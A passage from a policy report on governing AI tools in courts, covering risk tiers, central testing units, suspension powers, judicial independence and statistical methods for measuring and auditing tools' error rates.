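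That is a sensible trade for a tool with a measured and very low error rate, but the draft sets no error rate, test or expiry date for the certificate. All tools would have an audit at least once a year, so a fault could persist for many months between audits. Class verification also lacks the ban on personal data that applies to the fast thirty-day approval. A program that schedules hearings and uses the parties' names would not qualify for the fast approval but could still get the certificate.

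The draft does ban some uses outright, including scoring people on their risk of fleeing or reoffending. It requires explainability documents from suppliers of "High-Risk AI Tools" but never defines that term.

### Five tools, sorted

Suppose a court system uses three tiers of oversight. In the light tier, the court registers the tool, tests it briefly, gives staff a way to report errors and checks once a year whether the use has changed. The standard tier adds a test on the court's own material, human checks of the riskiest outputs and a monthly sample audit. The full tier adds approval from outside the court, a trial on closed cases, a check of each important output against its source, and a named person who can suspend the tool the same day.

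**Keyword search of published case law** needs only light oversight. The judge opens the judgment itself, so she will usually notice a wrong result. A missed precedent is harder to spot, but the lawyers are searching too. Before the search engine is released, a librarian tests it with 50 searches for which the leading cases are known. The yearly check is mainly to see whether it has started generating answers.

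**Anonymising judgments for publication** belongs in the standard tier. It can't change who wins, but if the tool misses a child's name and other websites copy it, the court cannot take it back, and the family may be the first to notice. Staff test the tool on judgments already anonymised by hand. A clerk reads every family and sexual-offence judgment before publication, and the rest are checked only through the monthly sample.

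**Transcribing hearings (standard).** A missing "not" can reverse the meaning of testimony, but the court can correct the transcript as long as it has the recording. Staff test the tool on local accents and bad microphones. A clerk listens to the recording of any passage that a party disputes or a judge wants to quote. Each month, someone also compares randomly chosen passages with the audio. The court keeps the recordings until the time for appeal has passed.

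**Ranking new applications by urgency** gets full oversight because the list includes bail and protection orders, the volume is high, and a person ranked far down the list doesn't know that anything has gone wrong. The trial uses old applications whose urgency judges have already assessed. A duty judge sees every bail and protection-order application the same day, whatever its rank, and an automatic alert flags any application that nobody has opened in time. The monthly sample comes mostly from the bottom of the list, where the dangerous errors are.

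**Drafting small-claims decisions** needs full oversight because the output is nearly the decision itself, many parties have no lawyer, and few will pay for an appeal over a small sum. In the trial of the tool, judges compare its drafts with the decisions in closed cases. In live cases, the judge reads the claim and the defence before opening the draft. For the sample audit, a second judge decides some of the cases without seeing the draft.

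The legal models would sort the same tools quite differently:

| Use | Tier here | EU draft guidelines | Brazil | India's June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | Light | Not high-risk | Low | Allowed with approval; the user verifies results |
| Anonymisation | Standard | Not high-risk | Low | Probably open to class verification |
| Transcription | Standard | Not high-risk | Low, with a final human review | An officer must certify accuracy |
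| Urgency ranking | Full | Probably not high-risk | Probably low, with supervision | Probably open to class verification |
| Small-claims drafting | Full | High-risk | Low if the judge supervises and settles the text | Needs specific approval; a judge must decide |

The urgency ranking row is worrying because a tool that could leave someone in a cell or in danger at home would probably get light oversight under all three models.

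### How tiering fails

The people who classify a court's AI tool often want to use it. A Brazilian court that labels its tool high-risk takes on an impact assessment, audits and a public report, while a low-risk label requires only a short form. The national committee can reclassify a tool, either on its own initiative or in response to a reasoned request, and must publish its reasons. But the initial entry for a low-risk tool need contain little more than its purpose and origin, as described by the court, so the committee has little reason to doubt the label. If there are signs of a rights violation, the bar association and prosecutors can ask for the impact assessment, but a low-risk tool normally has none. As a safeguard that takes little work, outsiders could reclassify 20 randomly chosen low-risk tools each year after looking at real outputs. If they moved five to a higher tier, the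 court system would know that its labels were unreliable.

Even an honest classification can become outdated. Suppose a supplier adds a "summarise" button to a transcription tool, and within a month clerks are using it to brief judges. Under the Commission's examples, a tool that selects the key arguments from a transcript may no longer fall outside the high-risk class. But the class depends on the purpose the provider states in its manuals, sales material and technical documents, according to Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), and clerks don't change those documents by using the tool differently. India's draft would require fresh approval for any use beyond the approved purpose, and Brazil requires periodic reviews. Both rules depend on somebody noticing the change, and clerks may not recognise it. Courts could reassess a tool's class whenever the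 supplier adds a function, and occasionally check what staff use it for.

General assistants are even harder to classify because they have no single use. A judge might ask a chatbot to shorten a paragraph, then to summarise the claim, then to say which witness is more believable. In Brazil, that conversation would have moved from low risk to high risk within the same program. The resolution bars private and external language models from high-risk uses but lets judges take out their own subscriptions when their court offers no suitable tool, so the judge has to notice when a request becomes high-risk. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) points out that in the EU, using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose can make the user a provider, with all of a provider's duties.

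A single risk rating for the whole assistant won't work well, because a low rating would give the question about the witnesses too little oversight and a high one would give spell-checking in forms too much. Arizona's courts keep a list of generative tools that includes a category for public content only, which helps with confidentiality but not with errors. A more workable rule might allow a few named tasks, such as correcting the language of a finished text, and put everything else that concerns a live case in the full tier. Even the named tasks need some care. An opinion piece in the Deccan Herald notes that language models can lose meaning when they polish a text, and that the risk of a permitted use varies with the tool, the litigant, the type of case and its stage.

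The last problem is that tasks labelled "administrative" can also involve judicial actions. India's draft defines scheduling and listing (deciding when a case comes before a judge) as administrative functions. The European Commission treats assigning cases to judges as ancillary. Representatives of Victoria's Supreme Court told the law reform commission that courts need not disclose AI use in listing, though they conceded that listing can mix judicial and administrative actions. The law reform commission still recommended a public inventory that includes administrative tools.

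If a listing program misreads an arrest date and moves a bail hearing from Friday to Tuesday, the prisoner spends four more days in custody, and the judge who grants bail on Tuesday may never learn of the mistake. India's draft calls for stronger safeguards where personal liberty is at stake, but its definition of "administrative" works against this. Brazil's resolution comes closer to addressing the problem because it requires the national committee, when updating the risk categories, to consider whether harm would be hard to reverse, including harm from tools that automatically move cases along.

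A court system could sort AI uses by asking whether the output can change when, or whether, a judge hears someone who is in custody, in danger or facing a deadline. If it can, the use belongs in the full-oversight tier, whatever the use is called and whichever office runs the program.

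## Setting up a central technical unit

A court that sorts its tools honestly may still have nobody who can test them. A family court with six judges and a part-time IT officer knows that a transcription program matters but can't easily collect forty recordings in local accents, count the errors and argue with the supplier about them. A central technical unit does this work once for every court that wants the tool.

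Suppose forty courts want the same transcription program, and each would spend 60 hours testing it, 25 reviewing the contract and 15 on the approval, for a total of 4,000 hours. If a central unit instead spent 300 hours doing all three more thoroughly, and each court spent five hours trying the program in its own courtrooms, the total would be 500 hours. These figures are invented, but courts do duplicate this kind of work. The Victorian Law Reform Commission found that Victoria's County Court, Magistrates' Court and main tribunal had each run their own pilot of AI transcription.

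Pooling also makes rare faults visible. If a fault spoils one transcript in 500, a court that produces 200 a year will see it about once every two and a half years and assume it is a one-off mistake. Forty such courts will see it about 16 times a year between them, and if they all report to the central unit, somebody there will notice the pattern.

### Tasks and staff

Before a court buys an AI tool, the unit's staff test it on material with known answers, review the contract, and decide which uses to approve and which risk tier each belongs in. Afterwards, they keep a register of approved tools, collect error reports, organise sample audits and warn other courts about faults.

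Much of what the unit can do later depends on its contract with the supplier. The Supreme Court of India's draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026) lists useful terms. The supplier must report incidents, let court officials inspect the tool, hand over technical documentation, and use court data only for the agreed work. It may not retrain a model on court data unless the court's AI committee approves. The list doesn't cover ordinary updates, but if a supplier switches to a new language model, earlier test results become nearly worthless. A unit could ask for notice of such changes and for the right to keep the old version until it has repeated the test. A unit buying for forty courts has a better chance of getting those terms than one small court.

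A central technical unit needs more than technical skill. Victoria's courts already have an AI Working Group of 17 people, mostly from IT and business transformation, and the law reform commission mentions only one member who decides cases. The commission found that the group was junior and had little power to make decisions. It also warned that technical staff may treat bias as a technical property and overlook how it affects the fairness of a hearing.

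Britain's Justice AI Unit, in the Ministry of Justice, has a broader mix of staff. Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week* lists experts in AI, ethics, policy, design, operations and change management. A court unit would also benefit from a statistician, a contract lawyer and a few experienced clerks, because clerks know things engineers don't, such as which box on the legal-aid form people keep filling in wrongly. A mid-sized court system might need eight or ten people in all, but this is a guess. Deccan Herald's *Justice in the time of algorithms*, an opinion piece on India's courts, argues that court AI committees need skilled technical staff with a proper career path. Without one, good testers may well leave to work for the suppliers they were checking.

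### The power to suspend a tool

A unit that can only give advice is in much the same position as the people who warned about Robodebt. The unit needs the power to refuse a tool, to limit it to certain uses and to obtain logs and documents from courts and suppliers. Above all, it needs the power to switch a tool off quickly. If the legal-aid calculator wrongly refuses 30 people a week, waiting for a quarterly committee to meet could add almost 400 wrong refusals after somebody has found the fault.

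Rules can easily leave out this power. Under India's draft, a court's AI committee may suspend a tool after "due enquiry" if someone has broken one of the absolute prohibitions, such as the ban on scoring people's flight risk. If a tool simply malfunctions, the officer in charge of it reports the problem to the AI secretariat, the committee's permanent office, which must start remedial measures without delay. It is unclear whether those measures include suspension, and the committee need only meet once every three months.

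A two-step rule would be quicker. Two or three named officers in the unit could each immediately suspend a tool for up to ten working days if they had reason to suspect it was repeating a material error. A panel chaired by a judge would then confirm, narrow or lift the suspension. Suspending a tool should require less evidence than approving one, because a mistaken suspension usually leads to a few days of manual work.

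That only holds if the courts can still do the work by hand. HMCTS could hardly have turned off the database that held its case files, and an officer who knows that a suspension will stop all hearings will find reasons to wait. India's draft handles this well by requiring every high court to have a manual or other fallback for each tool and to test it periodically. When a tool fails or someone suspends it, the secretariat activates the fallback and notifies the committee within 24 hours.

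### Two designs in operation and two plans

England and Wales has the simplest design. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published on 9 October 2026, covers tools used by judges or on their behalf. Legal Cheek reports that a steering group under the lead judge for AI will be the "sole route for oversight" of developing, piloting and deploying these tools, and that people can escalate concerns to it. The group considers legal, ethical, operational, security and data protection issues before a new product or use goes ahead, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*.

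Judges may use only approved tools. According to *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026), a tool must keep its data in the UK, have enterprise data protection (roughly, the stricter terms suppliers offer to organisations) and have web access switched off. These conditions protect confidential papers but do little for accuracy, since a tool could meet all three and still drop the "not" from a witness's answer. The judiciary tested reliability in its pilots, which included summaries, transcription, redaction and chronologies, and a judge must still review every output. But the reported conditions include no maximum error rate, and neither Legal Cheek nor Scottish Legal News mentions a power to suspend a tool.

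The English group has had its exclusive role for only two months, so it has no record to assess yet. Its chair, Sir Colin Birss, is the lead judge for AI and was due to become Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice, in November. A judge with both jobs would have little time for test reports.

Brazil has more experience. Besides reclassifying tools, the national committee of the Conselho Nacional de Justiça (CNJ) can order audits, set audit standards and restrict or ban commercial language models. Judges and CNJ officials have votes on the committee, while the bar, prosecutors, public defenders and civil society may only speak. In an emergency the chair can act alone, subject to the committee's later approval. The CNJ's 2025 resolution requires corrective measures if a tool proves biased or breaks the resolution's principles. These can include suspending the tool (immediately or on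 a set date), correcting it or, if necessary, removing it permanently. If the bias can't be removed, the tool must be discontinued. The resolution doesn't specify who must order these steps.

Brazilian courts build or buy their own tools and register them on Sinapses, a shared platform for storing, testing, training, distributing and auditing AI models. This is meant to let a court take over a tool that another court has already tested. CNJ's *Ata N. 2395889* (2025), the minutes of the committee's meeting on 7 November 2025, records that uptake by the courts was low but gives no reason. At that meeting, the committee decided to diagnose the problem and redefine what Sinapses was for. Two days earlier, it had sent the courts a circular giving them ten days to list their AI projects, so it evidently lacked a complete list.

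In February 2026, a new chair, Rodrigo Badaró, promised to map the courts' tools, update Sinapses, stop courts from paying twice for the same work, and organise a response to incidents, according to Estado de Minas' *O NOVO COMITÊ NACIONAL DE IA* (2026). Sinapses then had 174 registered projects, according to Correio Braziliense's *'Sem cuidados, não teremos Justiça', diz conselheiro do CNJ sobre IA* (2026). Badaró wanted more courts to use proven projects such as Berna, a program from the state court of Goiás that analyses new claims for signs that people are misusing the courts. But the saving comes from reuse, which the number of projects doesn't measure, since courts could have built all 174 separately.

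Motta (2026), in *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna*, reports on a CNJ survey of 1,041 Brazilian judges, published in December. It found that 84% used AI, many through commercial tools that they paid for themselves. The CNJ has dropped the idea of banning private tools, but it amended the resolution during 2026. Queiroz (2026), in *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA*, notes that courts must automatically record when judges use generative AI to draft, which will be hard to do for a chatbot on a judge's private account. None of this is evidence that courts have adopted Sinapses.

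India's draft is the most elaborate of the four. A full-time apex body at the Supreme Court would set minimum standards with the help of five committees and a research centre. The Supreme Court and each of the 25 high courts would also have an AI committee of judges, with a secretariat headed by an officer of district-judge rank. That makes 26 committees and 26 secretariats. Both the apex body and the court committees could approve tools, but no rule makes one court's approval valid in another. A single transcription program might therefore need 25 impact assessments, and a central unit is meant to prevent such duplication. The draft does better at sharing lessons from incidents, since a high court's secretariat that learns of an incident must pass the lessons on to the other high courts and the apex body.

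Victoria's plan is more modest. The law reform commission recommends a technology and innovation committee with members from every court, and a lead judge for AI in each court who gets time away from hearings to do the job. The committee would make recommendations to the Courts Council, the governing board that includes the heads of the courts, and each head would be responsible for carrying them out. As described, the committee could not suspend a tool by itself. Meanwhile, the courts are still making their own rules. *AI practice note, guidelines issued for Victorian County Court users, judicial officers* (Carolino, 2026) reported in June that the County Court had issued its own.

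| Design | Status | Who approves tools | Who can suspend them |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | In operation, in its present role since October 2026 | The steering group | Unclear; concerns go to the steering group |
| Brazil | In operation since 2025, with low recorded use of the platform | Mostly each court; the committee can restrict commercial language models | Unclear, although the rules provide for suspension |
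| India | Draft of June 2026 | The apex body or a court's committee; the secretariat for some administrative tools | The committee for prohibited uses; unclear for ordinary errors |
| Victoria | Recommendation | Each court, with advice from the committee | Presumably each court |

### Independence from ministers and senior judges

Judges have to decide cases without pressure from the government, which is often a party to them. A central unit could give ministers a new way to influence judges, because ministries often pay for court computers. In England the Ministry of Justice has an AI steering group that includes leaders from HMCTS. The deputy prime minister, David Lammy, promised more than £12 million in extra funding for the Justice AI Unit. Computer Weekly's *Deputy prime minister vows to reform justice system with AI* also describes J-AI, a program that helps judges schedule cases and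 flags those that need action. Lammy wants it used nationally as soon as possible if the pilot succeeds. Shorter queues are a fair aim, but a ministry under pressure to cut them might accept a program that pushes complicated cases down the list. Testers who worked for that ministry would then have to object to their own minister's project.

The usual remedy is to let judges decide while the ministry supplies money and engineers. The UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, whom the Victorian commission cites, recommends that judges decide whether to use AI and which tools. A judge chairs England's steering group. India's apex body would have at least twelve members, including six judges and one official from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. That official would be better as a non-voting adviser.

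Funding is harder to make independent of government than administration is. Victoria moved its court administration from the justice department to an independent body in 2014, but an earlier technology committee there still closed in April 2024 because funds were short. A budget fixed for several years might protect a unit better than adding another judge to its board.

Senior judges can threaten judicial independence too. A trial judge shouldn't take instructions from a chief justice about a case, but a compulsory drafting tool whose template suggests low damages for pain could influence thousands of cases without any instruction. The unit's authority should therefore be limited to the tools themselves. It may forbid a program, but it may not require judges to use one or rate judges based on the logs.

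Brazil went further and left the courts wide freedom to develop their own tools, which may have led to the low uptake of Sinapses. Judicial independence doesn't seem to require that much freedom. Even if untested software is banned, a judge who may always write the judgment without AI is as free as judges were before AI existed.

### Local practice, shared mistakes and queues

A transcription program that a central unit approves after testing it on clear recordings may fail in a rural courthouse with one microphone and a noisy fan. Australia's national framework for AI assurance, which the Victorian commission quotes, warns that tests in tightly controlled settings may miss the real risks. This is why the example above includes five hours of local trial, and a court should be able to reject a centrally approved tool that fails its trial. With lead judges like Victoria's, each court would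 have someone to raise such problems. Ideas can also come from the courts, as with Berna.

A more serious danger is that one bad approval could spread to every court. Suppose forty courts each test a faulty tool on their own, and each has a 10% chance of missing the fault. On average, four courts will adopt the tool. A better-equipped central unit might have only a 2% chance of missing it, which lowers the average to 0.8 courts, but when it does miss the fault, all forty courts get it. Form E was this kind of failure, because HMCTS put one wrong formula online for everybody.

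Letting each court choose its own tool gives less protection than expected, since forty different suppliers may all rely on the same language model. It seems better to keep the single approval and release the tool in stages, to two courts for a month, then to ten, and then to the rest if the sample audits are clean. The unit can also keep a second approved tool ready. Canadian guidance encourages courts to trial several tools at once, mainly to find the best fit, and the runner-up could serve as the spare.

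The most likely everyday problem is a queue. A steering group that meets monthly and decides three proposals each time would need almost five years to get through Brazil's 174 registered projects. Judges won't wait that long when they can get a chatbot for a small monthly fee. The Brazilian survey doesn't show whether judges turn to private tools because approval is slow or because their courts offer nothing good, but either way they end up with software that nobody has tested for them.

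India's thirty-day route for low-risk administrative tools is one way to reduce delays. A unit could also let a light-tier tool go ahead on registration alone unless the unit objects within two weeks. Full-tier tools should wait however long the queue is. To shorten that queue, the unit needs more testers, and it should publish its waiting times so that its funders can see the need.

### Who checks the unit

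A unit that has approved a tool has a reason not to find fault with it later, and a stronger one if it also built the tool. HMCTS managers called off the checks of their own database in 2024, and an outsider had to establish how little they knew about the damage. India's draft would give the secretariats a similar conflict, because they would supervise testing before release, approve some tools themselves and audit private suppliers' systems. The draft requires all audits to be in-house and bars giving source code, algorithms or datasets to a third party for an audit outside the court's premises.

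Audits can respect the good reasons for protecting code and case files. An auditor can compare a transcript with a recording without seeing the source code, and can do it in a locked room at the courthouse. The unit should at least keep its builders and testers separate. Once a year, outside reviewers could recheck a random sample of the cases its own auditors have passed.

The law limits who these outsiders can be. Article 55(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, bars data protection authorities from supervising how courts process personal data when they act in their judicial capacity. Courts still have to obey the GDPR, and its recitals suggest that special bodies within the judicial system supervise them instead. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a Dutch case about a court that had let a journalist see documents from a case file. It held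 that "judicial capacity" covers data processing in specific cases and any other judicial activity where supervision could influence judges' independence. An AI summary of a custody file almost certainly falls within the exemption, but the court's payroll program does not. The UK has kept a similar exemption.

Article 74(8) of the AI Act requires each EU country to choose a market surveillance authority for high-risk court tools, either its data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions of independence. That authority may not affect judges' independence or interfere with their judicial work. A country can therefore have an authority that may examine the tool but not how a judge handles personal data with it. If a drafting tool kept inventing precedents, the authority could demand the provider's documents and order it to correct or withdraw the tool. It presumably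 couldn't read a judge's notes or tell a court to reopen a case. It is less clear whether the authority could take logs from live cases as evidence, and practice won't settle this soon because the duties for these tools start only in December 2027.

The authority will also have less to enforce for tools outside the high-risk class, such as hearing transcription, so a court system has to invite outside reviewers for those itself. It could invite a national spending watchdog, since the UK's National Audit Office has already examined court software without intervening in individual cases. It could also invite testers from another country's courts, who would have no stake in the original approval. Judges have little reason to fear for their independence if the reviewers look only at closed cases, report on the tool, and leave any decision to reopen a case to the courts.

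## Measuring a tool's error rate before and after release

Whoever approves a tool, and whoever later rechecks that approval, needs to know how often it makes material errors. A supplier's figure rarely settles this, because the supplier tested the tool on other people's documents and chose what to count as an error. A court system can get its own figure in seven steps:

1. Write down what counts as a material error in this particular task.
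2. Build a *reference set*, a few hundred of the court's own closed files with answers that people have checked.
3. Fix a pass mark before anyone sees a result.
4. Run the tool on the reference set.
5. Run it on live cases for some weeks without letting anyone use the output.
6. If it passes, release it and audit random samples of its work.
7. Run the reference set again after every model update.

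### Defining a material error

Counting invented cases is an easy way to score a legal research tool, but it misses many errors. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) uses the term *legal warrant* for what a sound citation provides: an authority that supports the claim in the right jurisdiction, on the right date and at the right stage of the case. Citations to real judgments often fail that test. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, cites a public list of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, and in 933 of them someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, point out that a court must usually apply the law in force when the events happened, so a tool that quotes today's rent statute perfectly may be materially wrong about a 2023 tenancy.

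The main danger with summaries is omission. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) proposes checking them fact by fact, for both missing and unsupported facts. In a court, a lawyer could read the file first, list the facts that might affect the result, and only then open the summary. Someone who starts with the summary will tend to accept its selection of facts.

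Engineers usually score transcription by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. A witness may speak 8,000 words in an hour, so a rate of 3% means about 240 mistakes. All of them could be harmless, or one could be a missing "not" that reverses the meaning of an answer. A better measure is the number of passages in which the meaning of the testimony changed.

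The definition must also say whether errors are counted by claim or by answer. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, which search a set of documents and write answers from what they find. When one system built on GPT-5 answered questions about the GDPR, only 1.5% of its claims were wrong or unsupported. But its answers contained about 18 claims on average, and 20.1% of them had at least one wrong or unsupported claim. A supplier could truthfully advertise either number. Because a judge relies on the whole answer, the court should measure the share of answers that contain at least one such claim.

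Two reviewers should then try the definition on the same files. Suppose each reads 50 summaries and flags five, but only two of the flagged summaries are the same. They agree on 44 of the 50, or 88%, yet disagree on six of the eight that at least one of them flagged. In that case the definition needs more examples before anyone uses it to pass or fail a tool.

### Building the reference set

The test files should resemble the court's ordinary work, including handwritten forms, recordings from bad microphones and letters from people without lawyers. Recent unpublished files are best, because a language model may have been trained on published judgments. The supplier shouldn't see the test files, or it could tune the tool to them.

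Some of the test questions should have no right answer, because otherwise a court won't learn what the tool does when no precedent exists. Demir used a collection of US legal questions, each with a passage from a judgment and five possible holdings (legal rulings) for a case cited in it. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case and added the option "none of these". Six language models still chose a holding in 38% to 86% of those questions, although the best of the six had scored 88.2% on the original version. These were mostly small, cheap models at their lowest reasoning settings, so stronger ones may well do better. Das and colleagues also found weak performance on questions that rest on a false assumption, such as how to extend a deadline that nobody can extend.

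The people who write the reference answers also make mistakes. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), a test of legal research products, used 200 questions and reference answers from US law firms, and the testers discarded a question because its wording was wrong. So a second person should check every reference answer, and reviewers need a way to report when they think the tool is right and the reference is wrong.

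A court would also benefit from having clerks do some of the same tasks without AI, with reviewers who don't know which outputs came from a machine. Vals AI did this with lawyers, whose weighted average score was 69%, compared with 74% to 78% for the four AI products. Without such a comparison, a court might reject a tool for missing a material fact in 3% of files even though its own clerks miss one in 6% of files. Even at equal error rates, the tool could pose a different risk because its errors may come from a systematic fault.

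### Error rates in published tests

In Vals AI's July 2025 test, at least two lawyers or law librarians scored each answer without knowing who or what had written it. The AI products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, the part of the score that covers substantive correctness. Suppliers could withdraw before publication, so the results may make the products on the market look better than they are. Demir cites an earlier test in which commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries.

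In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations against legal databases. They counted a citation as false only if the case did not exist or its name did not match its reference number. A real case cited for the wrong point would pass, so their error rates are minimums.

A tool's error rate can also depend on the type of source it cites. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked every mention of a statute or precedent in essays by o3, an older OpenAI model. Mentions of precedents were false far more often than mentions of statutes. A court that tested a tool mostly on statutes would therefore underestimate its error rate on case law.

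The most relevant figure for summaries comes from British asylum decisions, which officials make rather than judges. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers small pilots, run between May and December 2024, of a tool that summarises interviews with asylum seekers. According to the government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, specialists checked every summary before use and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Of the officials who used the rest, 23% were not fully confident in them. These officials never saw the removed summaries, so their experience is a poor guide to how the tool would perform without the specialists' checks.

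| Test | Task | What counted as an error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals AI | 200 US research questions, four products | Marks lost for incorrect content | 78–81% accuracy |
| Das and colleagues | 317 questions on the GDPR and a civil code, eight systems | An answer with at least one wrong or unsupported claim | 8–48% of answers |
| Liu and colleagues | 92 drafting requests, eight ChatGPT models | A case that does not exist or has the wrong name | From about 25% of citations down to 1.2% |
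| Demir | 1,670 questions with no correct holding, ten models | Choosing a holding anyway | 30–86% of questions |
| Japanese bar exam | Exam essays by o3 | A false mention of a legal source | 14.8% for statutes, 66.9% for precedents |
| Home Office | Summaries of asylum interviews | Inaccurate or missing information | 9% of summaries |

These rates range from about 1% to 86%, largely because the testers set different tasks and counted different things. None of them can replace a test on a court's own files.

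Courts have published much less about transcription and translation tools. DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab (2026), two Indian research organisations, found that Indian courts usually introduce these tools through pilots, with little disclosed about how the tools were validated. In October 2025 the Kerala High Court nevertheless directed every court in the state to record witness testimony with one transcription tool, Adalat AI.

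### What a sample of 300 files can show

A tool may still make material errors even if a reviewer finds none in 300 randomly chosen files. If it were wrong in 1% of cases, the chance of 300 clean files in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The reviewer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of clean files gives approximately the same limit, so 60 clean files would show only that the rate is below about 5%.

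If the reviewer finds six errors in 300 files, the best estimate of the error rate is 2%, with a 95% range from about 0.9% to 4.3%. In a court system that produces 20,000 summaries a year, that range means about 180 to 860 materially wrong summaries. Finding 24 errors in 1,200 files would give the same estimate but narrow the range to roughly 1.3% to 3%. The size of the court system makes little difference, since a sample of 300 is almost as informative about 200,000 cases as about 5,000.

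A sample of this size usually contains no rare errors. If a fault affects one case in 1,000, a sample of 300 has a 26% chance of including at least one affected case. The reviewer would need about 3,000 files for a 95% chance. For rare faults like the one that hid documents in the English courts, an automatic check on every case works better.

### The silent trial and the pass mark

A reference set contains closed files, and new cases may differ from them. In a silent trial, the tool processes live cases while judges and clerks work as usual and never see its output. Reviewers later compare that output with the court's own work. Hiding the output protects the parties from the tool's errors and keeps the comparison valid. If a judge read the tool's summary before deciding, automation bias could carry a mistake from the summary into the decision, and the two would match despite the error.

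The court should fix the pass mark in advance, because people who have spent six months on a tool will find reasons to excuse a result just below the line. The mark also has to allow for chance. Suppose the court wants a material error rate of no more than 2% and passes any tool with six or fewer errors in 300 files. A tool with a true rate of 3% would pass about one time in five. If the court allows only two errors, a tool with a true rate of 2% has about a 6% chance of passing. However, a good tool with a true rate of 0.5% would fail about one time in five and need a second, larger test. For a tool that drafts decisions, the stricter limit seems worth the extra testing.

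A court needs more than one overall error limit. It might allow two errors in 300 in general but fail any tool that gets a single custody deadline wrong. It should also limit how often a tool declines to answer, or a supplier could pass by making it refuse every difficult question. Demir also tested decision models, which choose between fixed options and give a probability for each instead of writing text. The most cautious model chose a wrong holding least often, in 30% of the questions with no correct holding, but it also answered "none of these" in 26% of the questions that had one. The court has to decide how many needless refusals it would accept to avoid one wrong citation. Demir tried ratios of one, five and ten, and knew of no research that measured the right one.

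### Auditing samples after release

After release, the auditors draw their sample at random from all the outputs in the audit log. Complaints and appeals are useful leads, but they can't replace the sample. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021), a draft report on US agencies that decide individual claims, explains that people who lack money or a lawyer often don't appeal even when they have a good case. People who wrongly win have no reason to appeal.

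The unit needs a rule for how many errors in a month justify action. Suppose it audits 100 outputs a month from a tool with an accepted error rate of 1%, and investigates whenever it finds four or more errors. If the true rate is still 1%, chance alone would trigger an investigation about once every four and a half years. If an update raised the true rate to 5%, the audit would have about a 74% chance of triggering an investigation in the first month and a 93% chance within two.

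A simple random sample can miss a problem that affects a small group. Suppose 1,000 of the 20,000 summaries concern people who gave evidence through an interpreter, and the tool makes material errors in 10% of these and 1% of the others. A random sample of 300 would contain about 15 of the interpreted cases, and there would be a one-in-five chance that all 15 had no material errors. The overall error rate would be 1.45%, and the tool might well look acceptable.

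If the auditors instead took 150 files from each group, they would expect about 15 errors among the interpreted cases and one or two among the rest. They would then have to weight each group's error rate by its share of the caseload to get the overall rate. Dividing the total errors by all 300 files would give 5.5%, almost four times the true figure.

The same method works for serious cases. An error in a custody case does far more harm than one in a dispute over a parking fine, so a court has more reason to know the custody error rate precisely. An overall rate can also hide differences between groups. In the asylum pilot, 9% of summaries were faulty, but Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) points out that outsiders don't know how these were spread across nationalities, languages and levels of complexity. Ho, Marcus and Ray warn that weighting may lead officials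 to take more care with the cases they expect auditors to pick and less with everything else, so every type of case should keep some chance of selection.

AI can do part of the searching for errors. Liu and colleagues planted errors in legal briefs and asked models to find them. GPT-5 with search tools caught 84.4% of the false citations but missed almost half of the wrong page references. Its overall score implies that roughly six in ten of its alarms were false. Newer models are probably better, but an auditor who reads only what an AI checker flags won't see what it misses, so people should also read some of the files it passes.

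### Retesting after an update

Newer models are not always more accurate. Liu and colleagues found that the share of false citations fell from around 25% for early ChatGPT models to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document, which leaves people more to check. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports similarly uneven results for academic references. The share that were invented fell from 45.3% to 11.4% between two OpenAI models, but rose from 48.8% to 56.8% between two versions of Anthropic's Claude Haiku.

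The best way to compare the old and new versions is to run both on the same files. Suppose the old version gets 6 of 300 wrong and the new one gets 16 wrong, including two files that both get wrong. The new version has then corrected four of the old version's errors and made 14 new ones. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 3% of the time, so the unit has good reason to keep the old version. The unit should also replace part of the reference set each year, because the law changes and the supplier gradually learns what the test contains.

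### The Board of Veterans' Appeals

A court can do all this sampling correctly without improving any decisions. The best evidence comes from the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears disputes over veterans' benefits and used to decide about 50,000 cases a year. For more than a decade, it randomly selected 5% to 10% of its judges' draft decisions for an extra check by a team of experienced lawyers. If they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it.

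Random selection made this a natural experiment, because the selected and unselected cases were otherwise alike. If the review removed errors, the reviewed decisions should have done better on appeal. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared the two groups using nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. Review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the higher court sent a case back for more work (a remand). The working paper described the same result as no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals.

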